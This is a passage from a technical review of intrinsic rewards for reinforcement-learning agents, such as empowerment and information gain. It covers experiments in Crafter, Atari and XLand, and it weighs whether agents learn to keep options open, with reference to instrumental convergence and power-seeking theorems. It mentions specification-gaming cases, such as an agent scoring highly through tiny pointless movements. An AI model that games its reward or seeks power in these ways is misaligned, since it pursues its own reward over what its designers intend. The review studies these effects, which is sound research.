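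This leads to two different quantities. *Effective empowerment* is the information that one particular set of skills sends to the agent's later states. *Potential empowerment* is the most that any set of skills could send from the same starting state:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s),\qquad \mathcal E_{\text{pot}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathcal E_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)$$

Z is the randomly drawn label, π is the policy that carries out the skills, and S₊ is a state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Suppose an agent in the hall has three skills that lead to three different exits. Its effective empowerment is 1.58 bits, the same as the hall's potential empowerment. If two of the skills lead to exit 2 and the third to exit 3, effective empowerment is only 0.92 bits, while the hall's potential empowerment is still 1.58 bits.

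*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to a peak from which many trails lead down and stays there, keeping control without exercising it. Maximising effective empowerment produces a set of different descents, each of which exercises that control.

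### Skills Estimate Empowerment

Many earlier methods learned varied skills, usually from a fixed starting point, and did not teach the agent to find places where it would have more of them. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, combined the two in a method called *Skills Estimate Empowerment*, or SEE. It trains a *skill policy*, which carries out the skills, and a second policy that looks for good places to start them. The second can be called the *gathering policy*. Training repeats these steps:

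1. The gathering policy controls the agent for the first part of an episode.
2. The program then draws a skill at random and hands control to the skill policy for the rest. The label is a list of numbers, which mean nothing at first.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from the state where it began and a state that came later.
4. The skill policy receives a reward for reaching states that make its skill easy to identify, so the skills come to have different results.
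5. To score a state, the program draws eight skills and averages the identification reward it expects them to earn from there.
6. The gathering policy learns to reach high-scoring states, with this score as its only reward.

The reward in step 4 is

$$r=\log\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s')}{p(z)}$$

where s₀ is the state in which the skill began, s′ is the state it has now reached, q is the classifier's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill. With three equally likely skills and one exit for each, a good classifier is certain, and the reward is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In the side room every skill leads to exit 1. The classifier can't improve on p, so the reward is zero and the gathering policy learns to go right.

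The score is a lower bound on effective empowerment, which can't exceed potential empowerment. A low score can mean that a place offers little or that the agent hasn't yet learned what to do there. If the skill policy can open only exit 2, the hall scores no higher than the side room. In this respect, SEE's score resembles POWER for an agent that can't find optimal policies.

The switch within each episode keeps the two policies useful to each other. The agent practises its skills in the places the gathering policy reaches, which improves the scores for those places. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the ordinary starting point, the skills were still meaningful, but the gathering policy no longer found good places reliably.

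For the first 30 per cent of training, the program omits a term from the reward above. The term makes the score a proper bound on empowerment, but including it from the start discourages exploration. The program then phases it in, and it has full weight for the last fifth of training. Ji and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SEE never gets worse from one round to the next. However, the proof needs a perfect classifier, and they say that the assumptions fail in practice, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

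### Results in Crafter

The largest experiment uses Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights enemies, and can see only part of the world. The SEE agent received no reward for any of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. Ji and colleagues report that the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards.

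That earlier method, C-TeC, comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) and rewards the agent for actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. If all exits are equally familiar, this reward favours the hall that sends the agent out at random over the ordinary hall, whereas empowerment is zero in the random hall. The empowerment agent's lead of about two achievements suggests that seeking control works better in Crafter than seeking unpredictability.

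I would not read much into the exact size of the lead.

The study's text gives one billion steps, but its settings list two billion per run, plus 0.9 uncounted simulator steps per counted step to train the classifier. On the listed schedule, the term missing from the early reward was only 40 per cent phased in at one billion steps. Agents trained without that term throughout unlocked more than 9 achievements, although their scores no longer measured empowerment. Agents trained with it throughout unlocked far fewer. Some of SEE's success in Crafter therefore comes from the exploration that the early reward encourages.

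For scale, *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) describes a standard agent, IMPALA, that could solve all but four of the achievements. That figure is not directly comparable to the per-episode average, since it counts the achievements the agent could solve.

In one illustrated episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From that point, different skills led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Early in training, agents built what Ji and colleagues call houses, surrounding themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons.

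The achievement counts come from five training runs with different random seeds, each tested in 128 new worlds. The illustrated episode and the main pictures of tool use, house building and survival come from a single seed. Selected stills from the other four also show agents placing blocks, so building was not limited to one run. But there is no count of how often agents built houses, and no measurement of whether the builders lived longer.

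The empowerment reward explains why the agent learns to survive, because a dead agent has no empowerment. Crafting might still have been a by-product of staying alive, so Ji and colleagues compared SEE with an agent that earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived. That agent learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. This is good evidence that an empowerment reward does more than reward survival, though they describe the comparison in one sentence and give no figures.

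### Robots, a ball and blocks

Ji and colleagues also tested SEE in three simulated physical worlds. The first two use the same four-legged robot, ball and closed arena, and differ mainly in which variables count towards empowerment.

| World | What counts | What the gathering policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers that describe the scene | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays there | Spread out in different directions |
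| AntSoccer | The ball's two coordinates | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | Moves a gripper behind the cubes and keeps it there | Knock the cubes in different directions |

These results held on average over five seeds. Two older methods did worse. One was Mohamed and Rezende's, and the other was LatentGCE, which estimates empowerment from a simplified model of the world. In Ant, both barely moved the robot. In AntSoccer, LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the robot can do less with it. In BuilderBench, both disturbed the cubes and then failed to stay near them.

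Ji and colleagues wrote much of the code for these older methods themselves because no complete public version existed. They tested it on two simple problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box. LatentGCE found the right high-empowerment states and Mohamed and Rezende's method did not, as in earlier published results. The comparison therefore seems fair to LatentGCE, but it is weaker evidence of how well Mohamed and Rezende's method could do with more tuning.

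### Control over the wrong things

An agent trained on an empowerment reward earns reward for any difference it can make, including differences nobody cares about. The problem is worst in worlds with continuous positions. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without noise, K skills earn the maximum score of γ log K if their paths never share a state, however close the paths are. With 16 skills and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 3.96 bits.

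Suppose exit 1 led to a courtyard with 1,000 places to stand, each a millimetre from the next. A one-step count would give the side room almost 10 bits and the hall 1.58, so the agent would go left.

Designers deal with this by adding noise so that small differences don't count. Garg and colleagues add it to the agent's actions. Ji and colleagues add it to the classifier's input in the physical worlds, so a skill must change the scene by more than the noise to be recognisable. Even so, one version of SEE learned to make tiny movements in Ant that its classifier could recognise, and earned high scores without going anywhere.

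Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, replace empowerment with the logarithm of the volume of space an agent can reach without a collision, and multiply a navigation reward by this quantity. In a simulated obstacle course, a drone trained on the navigation reward alone succeeded in 82 per cent of 100 layouts. The most cautious of three drones trained on the combined reward succeeded in 99 per cent, but took about a second longer to clear the obstacle.

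Noise doesn't remove large but pointless differences, so the designer also has to choose which variables count. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the 12 entries of the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over health includes the ability to lower it, so an agent could have earned reward by learning to injure itself.

This choice makes the gathering of resources much less surprising. Twelve of Crafter's 22 achievements are for obtaining a material or a tool, and four more are for placing something the agent has collected or made. The achievement count therefore partly measures what the designers chose to reward. A run in which every variable counted toward the reward would show how much of the behaviour depends on that choice.

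In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, each of 125 flock members tries to keep control of its own heading, and the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, each member tries to keep many different views within reach, and the flock stays together and moves in one direction. Both objectives reward keeping options open, but they produce opposite patterns because they measure different kinds of options.

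### When one agent's options close another's

The agents described so far acted largely alone, but Shah and colleagues also linked two pendulums with an elastic tendon and let each maximise its own empowerment over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum had.

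The reward had no term for the other pendulum, so the dominance was a side effect of each agent pursuing its own control. When one pendulum instead maximised the other's empowerment, the weaker one could get upright at strengths too low for it to do so alone.

### Gathering control and spending it

A policy trained to reach empowered states gets no reward for using the options it finds there. In Ant, the gathering policy walks to the middle of the arena and stays. Ji and colleagues describe this phase as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it, since a robot that has walked to one wall can't immediately reach the others. SEE needs the second policy to use these options, and it picks skills at random because the method has no criterion for which skill would be worth using.

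Klyubin and colleagues had suggested that, with a long enough horizon, empowerment could also account for the benefits of using up resources. A predator that chases its prey uses energy and time, which lowers its short-term empowerment, but a meal prolongs its life and so raises its empowerment later. A longer horizon can make that later benefit visible, but in a small world it can also remove the differences in empowerment that guide the agent, as shown by the flat scores that Schneider and colleagues found at 32 steps.

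How an agent uses the options it has kept can distinguish a built-in objective from a task learned late. An agent that learns its goal inside the room goes right on its first move, just as the gathering policy does. If the experimenter then asks for exit 3, the task-trained agent takes it on its second move, while the gathering policy favors none of the exits and a random skill takes the requested exit only a third of the time.

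### Whether the options are worth having

An agent that gathers control might still be well placed for whatever task comes next. *The Geometry of Empowerment* contains a theorem that partly supports this hope. Suppose the world has finitely many states, and someone draws an independent reward for each from a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread everywhere. The agent then picks whichever of its existing skills earns most on average. Its expected reward J from a state s satisfies

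$$J(s)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.8$$

with the information in natural units, where 1 bit is about 0.69. Distinguishable skills thus guarantee some ability to profit from an unknown reward. In the two-door world, with the seven states' rewards scaled as in the theorem and γ near 1, the hall is guaranteed at least 0.5 and actually offers about 2.2.

This guarantee is too loose to determine which of two states is better. The misfiring hall has less empowerment than the room with two reliable exits, but under these rewards it is worth about 5 per cent more to an agent that picks its best skill. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a similar case with two and three final states.

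The guarantee disappears when some states are more likely than others to matter, because an agent can have great control over states that never carry a reward. It also fails in continuous worlds with smooth rewards, where any number of skills can lead to places that are distinguishable but so close together that they earn nearly the same reward.

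## Training an agent on an information-gain reward

An agent trained on information gain earns reward when an observation changes its beliefs about how its world works. It may stay alive and keep routes open because doing so lets it learn more, but it earns no reward for the options themselves.

### What one observation teaches

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, represent the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over Θ, the unknown rules of the world. If the agent has the history ξ and takes action a, its expected information gain is

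$$H(\Theta\mid\xi)-\mathbb E_{s'}\big[H(\Theta\mid\xi,a,s')\big]=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta\mid\xi,a,s')\,\big\|\,p(\theta\mid\xi)\big]\Big]$$

The left side is the agent's uncertainty before it sees the next state s′, minus its average uncertainty afterwards. The right side is the average distance between its new and old beliefs.

Suppose the hall in the two-door world has a new handle, and the agent thinks it equally likely to open exit 2 or exit 3. If the handle is reliable, one try removes all the agent's uncertainty, a gain of 1 bit. Now suppose the agent knows that the handle opens the wrong one of these two exits 20 per cent of the time. After one try it is only 80 per cent sure, so its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72 and the gain is 0.28 bits. If the experimenter restarts the world without erasing the agent's memory, a second try adds 0.18 bits on average.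 The expected gains can never add up to more than 1 bit, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

Exact beliefs are out of reach when the model of the world is a neural network. Houthooft and colleagues therefore replaced each weight in the network with a bell curve. After each step, their program calculates how the new observation would shift the curves, and adds the size of the shift to the task reward r:

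$$r'=r+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\big\|\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\big]$$

φ stands for the centres and widths of the curves, and η sets the weight given to exploration. The researchers tested the bonus on simulated control tasks that give a reward only for success, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with the bonus did much better.

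A network of this kind can be viewed as an infinite collection of ordinary networks. An approximation that needs less computation trains a few ordinary networks on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ, which happens in places the agent has rarely visited. After many coin tosses, all the networks predict heads with a probability of about 50 per cent, so the agent soon gets almost no reward for tossing a coin.

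### Prediction errors and noise

Many "curious" agents use a simpler reward, the prediction error of a single model. Belikov splits the uncertainty about the next observation into noise, which would remain even if the agent had learned everything it could, and information gain. Before the agent first tries the unreliable handle, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about which exit will open, of which 0.72 bits are noise and 0.28 bits are information gain. After many tries, the information gain is zero but the noise is still 0.72 bits, so the agent still gets a prediction-error reward for trying the handle.

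The next table compares an agent's expected rewards, in bits, for leaving a room. In the last row, exit 1 leads to one of two courtyards and the agent doesn't yet know which.

| Room | Expected prediction error | Information gain | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side room, already familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall as built, already familiar | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Hall that throws the agent out at random, already familiar | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
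| Side room with the unknown courtyard | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers call the attraction to noise the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the television there, agents with a prediction-error bonus took far longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually reached it reliably.

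One remedy is to reward improvement in the model's predictions. The model can't get better at predicting noise, so the reward for noise fades. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces both the original reward and this remedy to two papers that Schmidhuber published in 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proves that its version of the improvement reward rises and falls with information gain. Another remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that help identify the agent's own actions. Belikov considers this an easy workaround, but *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) warns that such features may still contain noise the agent can't control, which would bring the problem back.

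### Curious agents in Atari games

The best-known report of curious agents avoiding death comes from the main experiment in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They used game scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards.

The design removed a hidden incentive to survive. In ordinary training, the agent's expected future reward drops to zero when a game ends. If rewards are positive, this alone teaches it to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues point out that training an agent with a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive is enough to get a high score in some games, including Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They therefore hid the end of each game from the agent and let its expected reward carry over into the next one. This made death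 an ordinary transition from the current screen to the opening screen.

The agents still avoided dying. According to Burda and colleagues, this is because death returns the agent to a part of the game it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as play goes on, and losing the last life restores the familiar wall.

How much an agent loses by dying depends on whether its expected reward stops at death. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 finds 1 unit of surprise at every step, so its total discounted reward is 100. If its expected reward stops at death, it loses all 100 by dying. If the reward continues, but the agent has to replay 50 familiar steps without any surprises, it loses about 40. It would lose nothing if the restart were as surprising as the rest of the game.

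Curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75 per cent of the Atari games when the model used the better of two ways of representing the screen. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games so that novelty and success go together, which would limit how far the result extends beyond games. They also report in their main text that the agents avoided death, but they give no count of deaths there. Researchers could test their explanation for this directly by restarting the agent somewhere unfamiliar after each death and checking whether it stopped avoiding death.

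Since the reward has no term for survival, this behaviour is emergent option-keeping. It fits the informal idea of instrumental convergence well, because survival was a means to something else. The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't apply directly, though, because they assume each state has a fixed reward, while a prediction-error reward for the same screen falls as the agent learns to predict it.

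### When curiosity leads to danger

Later experiments show that curious agents avoid death only in some environments. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), the reward is the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The error is high on unfamiliar screens. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, the agent no longer has to predict random events.

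Burda and colleagues trained this agent on Montezuma's Revenge without the game score. It found more rooms when its expected reward continued past the end of a game than when it stopped there, and one run reached 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. They argue that stopping the reward at death could make an explorer too cautious to attempt a risky jump towards a secret room.

When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the score and the novelty reward together, the agents often settled into a dangerous routine after collecting all the points they knew how to get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. Losing a life could also produce a spike in the novelty reward.

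These agents were also bad at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two of the doors block the way to the last room, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. The novelty reward was too weak an incentive for the agents to save keys for the last room. They usually spent them on the easier doors, which gave an immediate reward, and rarely completed the level.

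In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) tested novelty-seeking agents in worlds that produce surprises on their own. In Tetris, the agents built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them, and played worse over time. Simulated humanoids jumped off a cliff, which let them fall in many different ways. Berseth and colleagues also trained agents on the opposite reward, for reaching states similar to those already seen in the episode. These agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and to brace themselves at the cliff's edge.

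One of the novelty rewards in that comparison was the same kind of prediction-error reward as in the large-scale Atari study. This kind of reward can therefore keep an agent alive in Breakout but lead it to die at a cliff, depending on where the surprises are.

### Options that lose their value

Empowerment depends on what the agent can do in a state, so the hall's empowerment stays at 1.58 bits however many times the agent visits. Information gain depends on what the agent doesn't yet know, so an agent rewarded for it should become less drawn to a place as it learns.

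Suppose each of the four exits leads to one of two kinds of courtyard, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent learns 1 bit from any exit and can take only one per episode, so on the first episode the hall's extra exits give it no reason to go right. If it remembers what it learned and plans across episodes, it tries each exit once. In four episodes it goes right three times and left once. This is the same three-to-one ratio as in the theorem, but it comes from a single reward. After that, the agent has no preference between left and right.

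An information-gain agent can also choose an irreversible step that reduces its options. If it already knows the hall but not what lies beyond exit 1, it goes left to gain 1 bit of information, although this leaves it with a single exit, whereas an empowerment agent goes right. People sometimes reason the same way about games. In a study by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, one player wondered aloud about dying just to find out what would happen.

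Two things can stop the reward from fading in practice. The first is that the agent's beliefs may be about the current state of the world, and information about that doesn't run out the way information about lasting rules does. In Belikov's example, each throw of a fair die gives about 2.58 bits of information about the current state, however well the agent understands dice.

The second is rescaling. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of the novelty signal as a serious drawback of the random-network method. Both Houthooft and colleagues and Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a measure of its recent size, which enlarges the remaining differences as the reward shrinks. An agent that has learned nearly everything may therefore keep seeking the last rare events instead of becoming indifferent, which could contribute to the jumping over skulls. To find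 out whether death avoidance fades, an experimenter would have to keep training long after the predictions stopped improving and count deaths throughout.

The two rewards can also complement each other. An agent needs a good model of its world to calculate empowerment, and information gain rewards it for improving that model. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) therefore combines the two rewards, by either adding or multiplying them.

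### People and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues compared entropy, information gain and empowerment in people and artificial agents playing Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues later trained agents on empowerment. They analysed data from 26 children aged 8 or over and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but received no goal and saw no score.

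Lidayan and colleagues also trained three kinds of agent, with 13 runs of a million steps each. One had a novelty reward inspired by information gain, another was rewarded for visiting varied states, and the third was rewarded for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. None had an empowerment reward.

Among both children and adults, entropy and empowerment had significant positive correlations with the number of achievements players unlocked, but information gain did not. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that varied experience may be a better guide than control early in exploration, and that control may be better later.

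These results are weaker evidence of what the players wanted than the names of the measures suggest. Lidayan and colleagues estimated one-step empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced and summed it over all states. The total therefore tends to grow as a player discovers what actions do. In the two-door world, someone who had tried both doors and all four exits would score 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits, even if their latest game had ended beyond exit 1. The measure records the control players have discovered over many games and doesn't show whether they kept their options open in any one game.

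Some of the correlation with achievements may also come from overlapping definitions. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can make, and the empowerment score counts distinguishable changes in much the same things, such as the player's inventory.

The information-gain measure depended only on how many times a player had tried each action in each state. The first try added ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the score and the second added 0.41, whether or not there was anything to learn. Lidayan and colleagues note that a player could score highly by trying many actions that do nothing. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence against information gain when it is defined as a change in beliefs.

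The agent with the achievement reward reached about the same empowerment as the one with the novelty reward, so a high empowerment score isn't enough to tell which kind of reward an agent had.

### Does an ideal learner seek empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity and the pursuit of control are equivalent for an ideal learner. If so, such a learner could seek power even without an external reward to pursue.

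Their starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world, weights each by its plausibility given what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to it that compares these predictions, ζ, with the optimal policy π\*, and they derive

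$$\mathcal E_\phi=\mathcal I-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*_i\,\big\|\,\zeta_i\big)\Big]$$

𝓘 is the information that the agent's actions transmit to its later states, and 𝓔 is an estimate that never exceeds it. As the agent learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the sum shrinks to zero. Because the estimate rises, Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent is maximising empowerment.

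The conclusion doesn't follow, because a better estimate of a quantity doesn't raise the quantity. Suppose the only reward in the two-door world is at exit 1. The optimal policy always goes left, so its actions carry no information. An agent that initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to going left has a gap of 1 bit. As it learns, the gap closes and the estimate rises from −1 bit to 0, but the agent has learned to enter the room with the least empowerment. If 𝓘 instead means the maximum over all policies, it is a fixed property of the starting state, so learning can't raise it either.

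The derivation also depends on a doubtful substitution. Empowerment involves the probability of an action given its result, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probability that the optimal policy assigned to the action beforehand. In the hall, an agent that chooses evenly takes exit 3 with a probability of one third, but anyone who then finds it beyond exit 3 knows which exit it chose. For a single action, the two probabilities always agree only if the result reveals nothing about the choice, in which case the information between action and result is zero.

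Hayashi and Takahashi list their idealised assumptions: the true world is among those the agent considers, computation and memory are unlimited, and the agent can approximate empowerment. The first two help to show that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Getting from good performance to empowerment requires the substitution, and showing that the empowerment is high also requires a tight estimate. They add in an appendix that the extra term can drop out of the agent's choices when the optimal policy is deterministic, so in that case the term can't be what makes the agent keep its options open.

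The link between curiosity and control has been illustrated with a choice between two regions, one of which offers both more actions and more knowledge. Both motives favor that region, so the example can't separate them. The side room with the unknown courtyard does, because an agent driven by curiosity goes left while one driven by empowerment goes right.

An ideal learner will still often gather information and put off irreversible choices, like the agent that waits for the lamp before it picks a door. It does so when the information is likely to bring more reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi set out to supplement this instrumental explanation.

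## Checking the evidence from agents trained on many tasks

An agent that faces a new task every few minutes might seem more likely than a chess program to learn a general habit of keeping its options open. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained such agents in XLand, the final one on about 700,000 games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) report that this agent changed plans, built a ramp and experimented with objects, although none of these was specified in its goals, and that it also fell into a chasm and couldn't get out.

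### Goals with several goal options

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and policies for the other players. The world has floors and ramps, along with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes.

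Goals combine simple physical conditions, such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something. A *goal option* is a set of conditions that must all hold at once, and a goal can offer several goal options. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when condition j of goal option i holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward in state s is

$$r(s)=\max_i\min_j\phi_{ij}(s)$$

The agent therefore earns 1 for every step on which at least one goal option is complete.

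Goal options are different from open futures. In the two-door world, the goal "be beyond exit 1 or beyond exit 3" has two goal options, and the agent loses one of them whichever door it takes. But it can still reach three exits if it takes the right door, and only one if it takes the left.

The agent observes the world from a first-person view, along with the forces on anything it holds and its own goal. It never observes its reward, which the training program uses to adjust the network, so it has to judge from its observations whether it has succeeded. It seems able to do this, since Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

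### Five generations of training

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program selected tasks on which the agent already did better than random actions but could still improve. It trained five generations of agents this way. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

The first two generations trained on *self reward-play*, which pays an agent for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again:

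$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

Stooke and colleagues used a reward meant to encourage exploration. If the goal is to hold a sphere, for example, the agent earns 1 for picking it up and 1 for putting it down. The ordinary reward discourages the agent from touching anything, because moving things could end a success it can't directly observe.

Self reward-play favours quick changes and gives no extra reward for keeping them reversible. An agent that can't undo its last change can't earn any more reward, but the program sets the discount rate to zero at each flip, so rewards after the next flip don't influence the agent's choice. An agent that throws the sphere out of reach forever earns as much for that flip as one that puts it down gently.

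After two generations, the best agent earned some reward in 91 per cent of test tasks, but often not much. Stooke and colleagues scored agents against the best mixture of earlier agents. Its median score across tasks was 79 per cent, and its score at the 10th percentile of tasks was 23 per cent. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of test tasks, with a median score of 112 per cent and a 10th-percentile score of 82 per cent. It earned nothing only in tasks that a human couldn't solve either.

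### The yellow sphere

In the first of three case studies, the goal has three options. One is to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, and another is to put it near a yellow sphere, which starts out of sight behind the agent. The agent picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, it sees the sphere, its estimate for that option jumps, and it takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.

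Stooke and colleagues say this hints that the agent intentionally decides which goal option to pursue. The agent clearly switched options, but this doesn't show that it was keeping options open, because both plans needed the pyramid and an agent that cared only about the orange floor would also have picked it up. A test of option-keeping could offer two routes to the floor, a short one that dropped the agent somewhere it could never reach a sphere and a longer one that didn't. An agent that took the longer route before it had seen a sphere would be accepting a longer trip to keep a possibility open.

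The switch is also less surprising given the design of the network. Its *goal attention* module estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing each goal option until the end of the episode. It makes another estimate for the goal as a whole. The design relies on the fact that a goal is worth at least as much as any one of its goal options:

$$V^*(g)\ge\max_i V^*(g_i)$$

If the estimate for one goal option exceeds the estimate for the whole goal, the module switches to the information relevant to that option. The agent still has to learn the value of each goal option, but the designers built in the comparison. In one experiment, replacing the module with a simpler design reduced performance by about 30 per cent.

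Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the agent tracked goal options it wasn't pursuing. They tried to predict from the network's activity which conditions currently held, and counted information as present if their predictions were at least 80 per cent accurate. They couldn't reach that accuracy for all the conditions in a goal, and concluded that the agent attends mainly to the goal option it is following. Their method could have missed information stored in another form, and the module does estimate a value for every goal option. Still, one would not expect this result from an agent that carefully protects its alternatives.

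### The ramp

In the second case study, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent walks around the block, then starts throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab in place, its estimate of future reward rises rapidly, and it walks up the slab to the pyramid.

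Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned, as a rule of thumb, to increase the entropy (disorder) of its surroundings when it doesn't know what to do. They think the rise in its estimate suggests it understood that it had found a solution.

Either way, the throwing is trial and error. Disorder doesn't necessarily keep options open, since a careless throw can put a useful slab out of reach.

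Freezing the slab comes closer to option-keeping, because it preserved a route that might otherwise have collapsed. But the agent's goal had only one goal option, reaching the pyramid, and the slab was the way there, so that goal is enough to explain the freeze. The agent also doesn't seem to have had a general skill of making new routes, since it failed in tasks that required several ramps to climb several floors.

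Self reward-play may have contributed to the throwing. It rewarded the final agent's predecessors for quickly changing whether their goal was satisfied, and each later generation started by imitating the one before. Retraining without self reward-play could test this, but the result would be hard to interpret. In an experiment on agents trained from scratch, removing self reward-play significantly reduced the share of tasks in which they earned any reward, so a retrained agent might throw less just because it had learned less.

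### The three cubes

In the last case study, the agent has to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is to line up the cubes with the purple one in the middle. The goal has three conditions, each true or false, so there are eight combinations, one of which gives reward. But only a tiny share of the cubes' possible positions produces that combination.

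The agent first brings all the cubes together. At about 10 seconds it looks at the result, in which the black and yellow cubes are too close, and starts to rearrange them. It repeats this until about 50 seconds, when it stumbles on a correct arrangement, inspects it and stops. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent was confused at first, and that experimenting may be a fallback for when it can't work out the answer.

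This is the clearest example of trial and error among the three. It has little to do with option-keeping, because the agent could undo every move. Once the agent found a rewarding arrangement, it left the cubes alone, which is expected because every further step in that arrangement earns reward.

Agents can learn to experiment without a reward for exploration. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes agents trained this way across many small tasks. In a game of choosing among three slot machines, they varied their choices at first and became more consistent as they gained experience. They did better than two standard exploration methods, but failed to explore when they had too little memory. The XLand agent could have learned to experiment in a similar way, but its training also included self reward-play, so we can't attribute its experimenting to the ordinary task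 reward alone.

Each case study describes a single episode, so it doesn't show how often the agent behaved that way. Stooke and colleagues measured some other behaviours much more thoroughly. To study whether agents avoided conflict, for instance, they took 13 versions of the agent from different points in training and tested every pairing in 1,000 worlds. A similar count of how often agents avoid irreversible steps would be far more informative than another case study.

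### The chasm

The gap tasks are the most direct evidence on option-keeping in XLand, and they count against it. The agent has to build a ramp to get near an object on the far side of a chasm, and there is no way out of the chasm. The agent fell in and remained trapped without earning any reward, when it could have stayed on the near side and still been able to build a ramp.

XLand's training worlds had no inescapable regions, so agents that dropped to a lower floor could always get out again. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agents assume they can't get trapped. There may be a simpler explanation. An agent that had never lost anything by falling would have no reason to be careful near edges, whether or not it represented such an assumption.

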